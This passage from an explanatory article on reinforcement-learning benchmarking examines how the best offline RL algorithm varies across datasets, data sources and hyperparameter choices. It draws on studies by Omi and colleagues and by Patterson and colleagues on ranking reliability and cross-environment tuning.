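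This can distort the literature even if every researcher is honest. Suppose five research groups each choose ten datasets at random and run the same algorithms. If each group has a 24.7% chance of finding a winner other than ACT, there is a 76% chance that at least one group will. If groups with this surprising result are more likely to publish, readers will see such results more often than they occur.

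### How often one dataset picks the winner

The published scores for each dataset also show how often a benchmark with only one dataset would pick the overall winner, ACT. ACT has the highest score on about 12 of the 57 continuous-control datasets (21%) and ties for first on about two more. Choosing one of the ten algorithms at random would pick ACT 10% of the time. BCQ and IQL each lead on about 13 datasets, slightly more than ACT.

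ACT leads overall because it seldom does badly. An algorithm that comes close to the top on almost every dataset does well on the IQM and the optimality gap, but its close seconds add nothing to its count of first places. Many of ACT's losses are tiny. On one dataset for a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, all ten algorithms scored between 1.006 and 1.032, so choosing the wrong one would make almost no difference. Other losses are large. ACT scored 1.50 on the pendulum dataset where three algorithms scored 11.13, including CQL, which came last overall.

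On Atari, BCP has the highest score on 18 of the 52 games (35%) and ties for first on six. With five algorithms, a random pick would be right 20% of the time. Comparing BCP with each rival separately shows how much depends on the size of the gap between them:

| Rival | Rival's IQM (BCP: 0.986) | Games BCP wins | Ties | Games BCP loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.953 | 24 | 8 | 20 |
| CQL | 0.911 | 32 | 4 | 16 |
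| DT | 0.840 | 42 | 0 | 10 |
| BCQ | 0.052 | 49 | 2 | 1 |

One game is therefore almost enough to tell whether BCP or BCQ performs better, but it is little help in comparing BCP with BC. The same was true of online algorithms on Atari, where one good game could separate algorithms only if their performance was far apart. Many of the differences between BCP and BC on single games are also within the margin of error.

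Even the comparison with BCQ has an exception on Private Eye, where BCQ averaged 5.67 and BCP 1.00, though BCQ's result is very uncertain (±3.9). A researcher who tested only on Private Eye would rank BCQ first, although it is the weakest of the five algorithms.

### The same task with different data

In offline learning, specifying the environment is not enough to specify the task, because the data matters as well. One of the environments asks a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to unlatch and open a door. It comes with three datasets:

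- **Human:** 25 demonstrations by a person controlling the hand remotely.
- **Expert:** episodes from a trained policy.
- **Cloned:** a roughly equal mix of the first two kinds of data and episodes from a policy that learned to imitate them.

On the human data, ACT scored 0.52 and DT 0.04. On the cloned data, DT scored 1.23 and ACT 0.06. On the expert data, they were nearly tied at 1.05 and 1.04. The robot, goal and simulator were the same in all three cases, so the reversal between ACT and DT must come from the data, tuning or chance. The confidence intervals are far too narrow for chance to be likely.

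Omi and colleagues divided the 57 datasets into five groups by who or what produced them, ranked the algorithms within each group, and compared the rankings. The average τ between groups was 0.164 by the optimality gap and 0.173 by the IQM. Without ties, a τ of 0.17 means that two groups agree on the order of about 58% of pairs of algorithms, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. For individual pairs of groups, τ ranged from −0.16 to 0.60 by the optimality gap.

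Part of this disagreement comes from the size of the groups, four of which contain only four to eight datasets. With random groups of the same sizes, τ was about 0.26. Dividing the datasets by source therefore lowered the agreement, but most of the gap from perfect agreement also appeared with random groups.

The ranking is quite repeatable as long as the datasets stay the same, so noise in the training runs is not the main reason the winner changes. Omi and colleagues calculated the overall continuous-control ranking twice, once from the best quarter of hyperparameter settings and once from fresh runs with five seeds. The τ between the two rankings was 0.94 by the IQM and 0.83 by the optimality gap.

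Omi and colleagues conclude that rankings transfer poorly between sources of data, but their five groups of datasets also differ in task. All eight scripted datasets come from PointMaze, where a point moves through a maze, and all six that combine a planner with a learned policy come from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot moves through one. The human data covers only the robot hand and a simulated kitchen, and most of the data from learning agents comes from the standard MuJoCo robots. The low τ could therefore reflect the tasks as much as the source of the data. The door datasets are better evidence that the source matters because they all use the same task, but they are only one example.

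The IQM of four algorithms in each collection of environments shows how far the leaders vary:

| Collection | Datasets | ACT | BCQ | DT | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo robots | 28 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Robot hand | 12 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| PointMaze | 8 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 2.13 | 0.16 | 1.91 | 1.53 |

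BCQ ranks first of the four algorithms in one maze collection and last in the other, so generalising from one set of navigation tasks to the other would be wrong. The four algorithms differ little on the MuJoCo robots, which make up almost half of the datasets.

### Predicting the winner from a description of the data

If the best algorithm depends on the dataset, a description of the dataset might help predict which algorithm will do best. After their experiments with the two Hoppers, Voelcker and colleagues had asked for this kind of link between measurable properties and results. Omi and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to estimate each algorithm's score from properties such as the source of the data, the average episode length and the number of observed quantities. They used these estimates to recommend the three algorithms with the highest predicted scores.

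They tested the recommender on unseen environments, first removing every dataset from the same family. The three recommended algorithms included the winner for 63.2% of the datasets, compared with 47.4% for the three best algorithms overall. A user who tried all three recommendations and kept the best would have had a normalised score 0.030 below the true winner's on average, compared with 0.091 below for the three best overall.

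The two most useful properties were the source of the data and the episode length. To check that the predictions didn't depend on training data from the same source, Omi and colleagues removed each of the four smaller sources from training in turn. The random forest's recommendations still included the winner for 64% of the 25 datasets from those sources, twice the rate of the overall ranking.

This is encouraging for the class claim because it suggests that researchers can partly identify which tasks are similar in the ways that matter. But the success is modest, since even with 57 datasets to learn from, the forest's three recommendations missed the winner more than a third of the time. The forest also needed results from many tasks before it could recommend anything.

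### Hyperparameters and seeds

Omi and colleagues usually tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm on each dataset, which let them compare the variation between settings with the variation between seeds. Settings mattered more than seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outliers. The size of the difference depends partly on how wide a range of settings they searched. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

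More seeds therefore can't make up for poorly chosen settings. They only make the misleadingly low score of a badly tuned algorithm more precise.

Tuning also changed the algorithms' ranking. When Omi and colleagues ran the original code for several algorithms on 49 of the continuous-control datasets, with the recommended or closest available settings, BCQ did better than IQL. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both the IQM and the optimality gap. Behaviour cloning had often been near the bottom in earlier comparisons, but it finished around the middle on continuous control once tuned, and second on Atari.

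For continuous control, most of the gain in score came from the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stopped tuning when the scores leveled off could still have the algorithms in the wrong order. On Atari, the ranking changed little after 10 to 25 settings, although the scores continued to rise.

Tuning separately on each task can create errors of its own. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with four online algorithms in six small environments. They ran every hyperparameter setting 250 times to establish the correct order in each environment. They then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs and counted how many reported a wrong order:

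| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These errors concern only the local claim, because the order found in each environment is compared with the correct order for that environment. They arise because a researcher who tries many settings, with only a few runs of each, may pick one that was lucky. The risk is greatest when scores vary widely between runs. With default settings, about 70% of DQN's runs on Cartpole scored around 20 and the other 30% around 250. The true average is about 90, but three runs have a 34% chance of all scoring around 20 and a 3% chance of all scoring around 250.

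The best setting can also depend on what the researcher wants. In the same task, DQN had its best successful runs at one learning rate, its best average at a higher one, and its fewest disastrous runs at an even higher one.

### One setting for all tasks

Patterson and colleagues propose that each algorithm should use a single hyperparameter setting in every environment of a benchmark. Their procedure has four steps:

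1. Run every setting in every environment a few times.
2. Normalise the scores. A run's normalised score is the share of all runs in that environment, by any algorithm with any setting, that it beats.
3. For each algorithm, choose the setting with the highest average over all the environments.
4. Run that setting many more times in each environment, for example 100 times, and report these results.

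The first step needs few runs because the third step averages results over all the environments, which cancels some of the noise. Most of the computing time can go into the fourth step, which involves only one setting per algorithm. Patterson and colleagues renamed the method the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning Benchmark when they published it in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

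Requiring one setting can change which algorithm wins. In this invented example, each algorithm has two possible settings:

| Algorithm and setting | Task X | Task Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, setting 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| A, setting 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B, setting 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| B, setting 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

With separate tuning, A averages 0.9 and B 0.7. With one setting for both tasks, A averages 0.65 and B still gets 0.7. The first result is relevant if an engineer can tune A for each new task; otherwise, the second is.

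Patterson and colleagues' four algorithms ranked in the same order under both procedures. DeepQ, their value-learning agent with a neural network, seemed reliable when tuned separately for each environment. But with one setting for all six, it did worse than random play in Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the setting that worked best overall did poorly on those two tasks in exchange for better results on the other four. A test on a single task can't reveal this kind of weakness, because shared and separate tuning are the same when there is only one task.

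They also applied the method to the open question of which kind of random noise to add to DDPG's actions. The noise can be independent at every step, or it can be Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which changes gradually from step to step. On 28 DMC tasks, they found with high confidence no meaningful difference in performance. The result is useful for choosing a default, and testing on only one or two tasks could easily have made one kind of noise look better. The two may still differ after separate tuning, or on particular tasks, since gains on some could cancel losses on others.

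The offline results suggest how much performance is lost by sharing one setting across environments. Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of the settings for each algorithm on each training environment and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. On 25 environments not used to choose them, the new defaults reached an IQM of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a software library's defaults and 0.93 for full tuning on each environment. The new defaults thus achieved half the improvement of full tuning, without any trial runs on the new environments.

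### From offline to online learning

The percentages from the offline study do not carry over directly to online reinforcement learning. An offline algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, so its score doesn't depend on how well it explores. An online algorithm collects its own data, and if it explores badly, it may never see the states it needs to learn from. Differences in exploration can therefore also change online rankings between tasks. But some of the offline reversals come from the source of the data, which has no exact online counterpart. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so with ten tasks, the rate of different winners online could be higher or lower than the offline rate of 25%.

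The offline study also tuned its algorithms better than many users could. Omi and colleagues chose settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which isn't an option for someone who uses offline learning because trial runs are unsafe. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this common practice undermines the main aim of offline learning. It reports that policies can be ranked reliably from recorded data alone, but only if the algorithm and the method for estimating values are chosen carefully. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) separates choosing a policy before deployment from choosing one after some trials in the real environment. An algorithm that wins after 200 settings have been tried might lose to one that is less sensitive to its settings if the user gets only one attempt.

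ACT is the "true" winner only on these 57 datasets. Omi and colleagues left out environments that every algorithm solved easily, and 28 of the 57 datasets come from one collection because those were available in the format they used. ACT would still win if the five collections counted equally, with an average IQM of 0.97, and DT would be second with 0.87. But some other weights would change the winner. For example, if only the two kinds of maze counted, BCQ would overtake ACT when PointMaze made up more than about 79% of the total weight.
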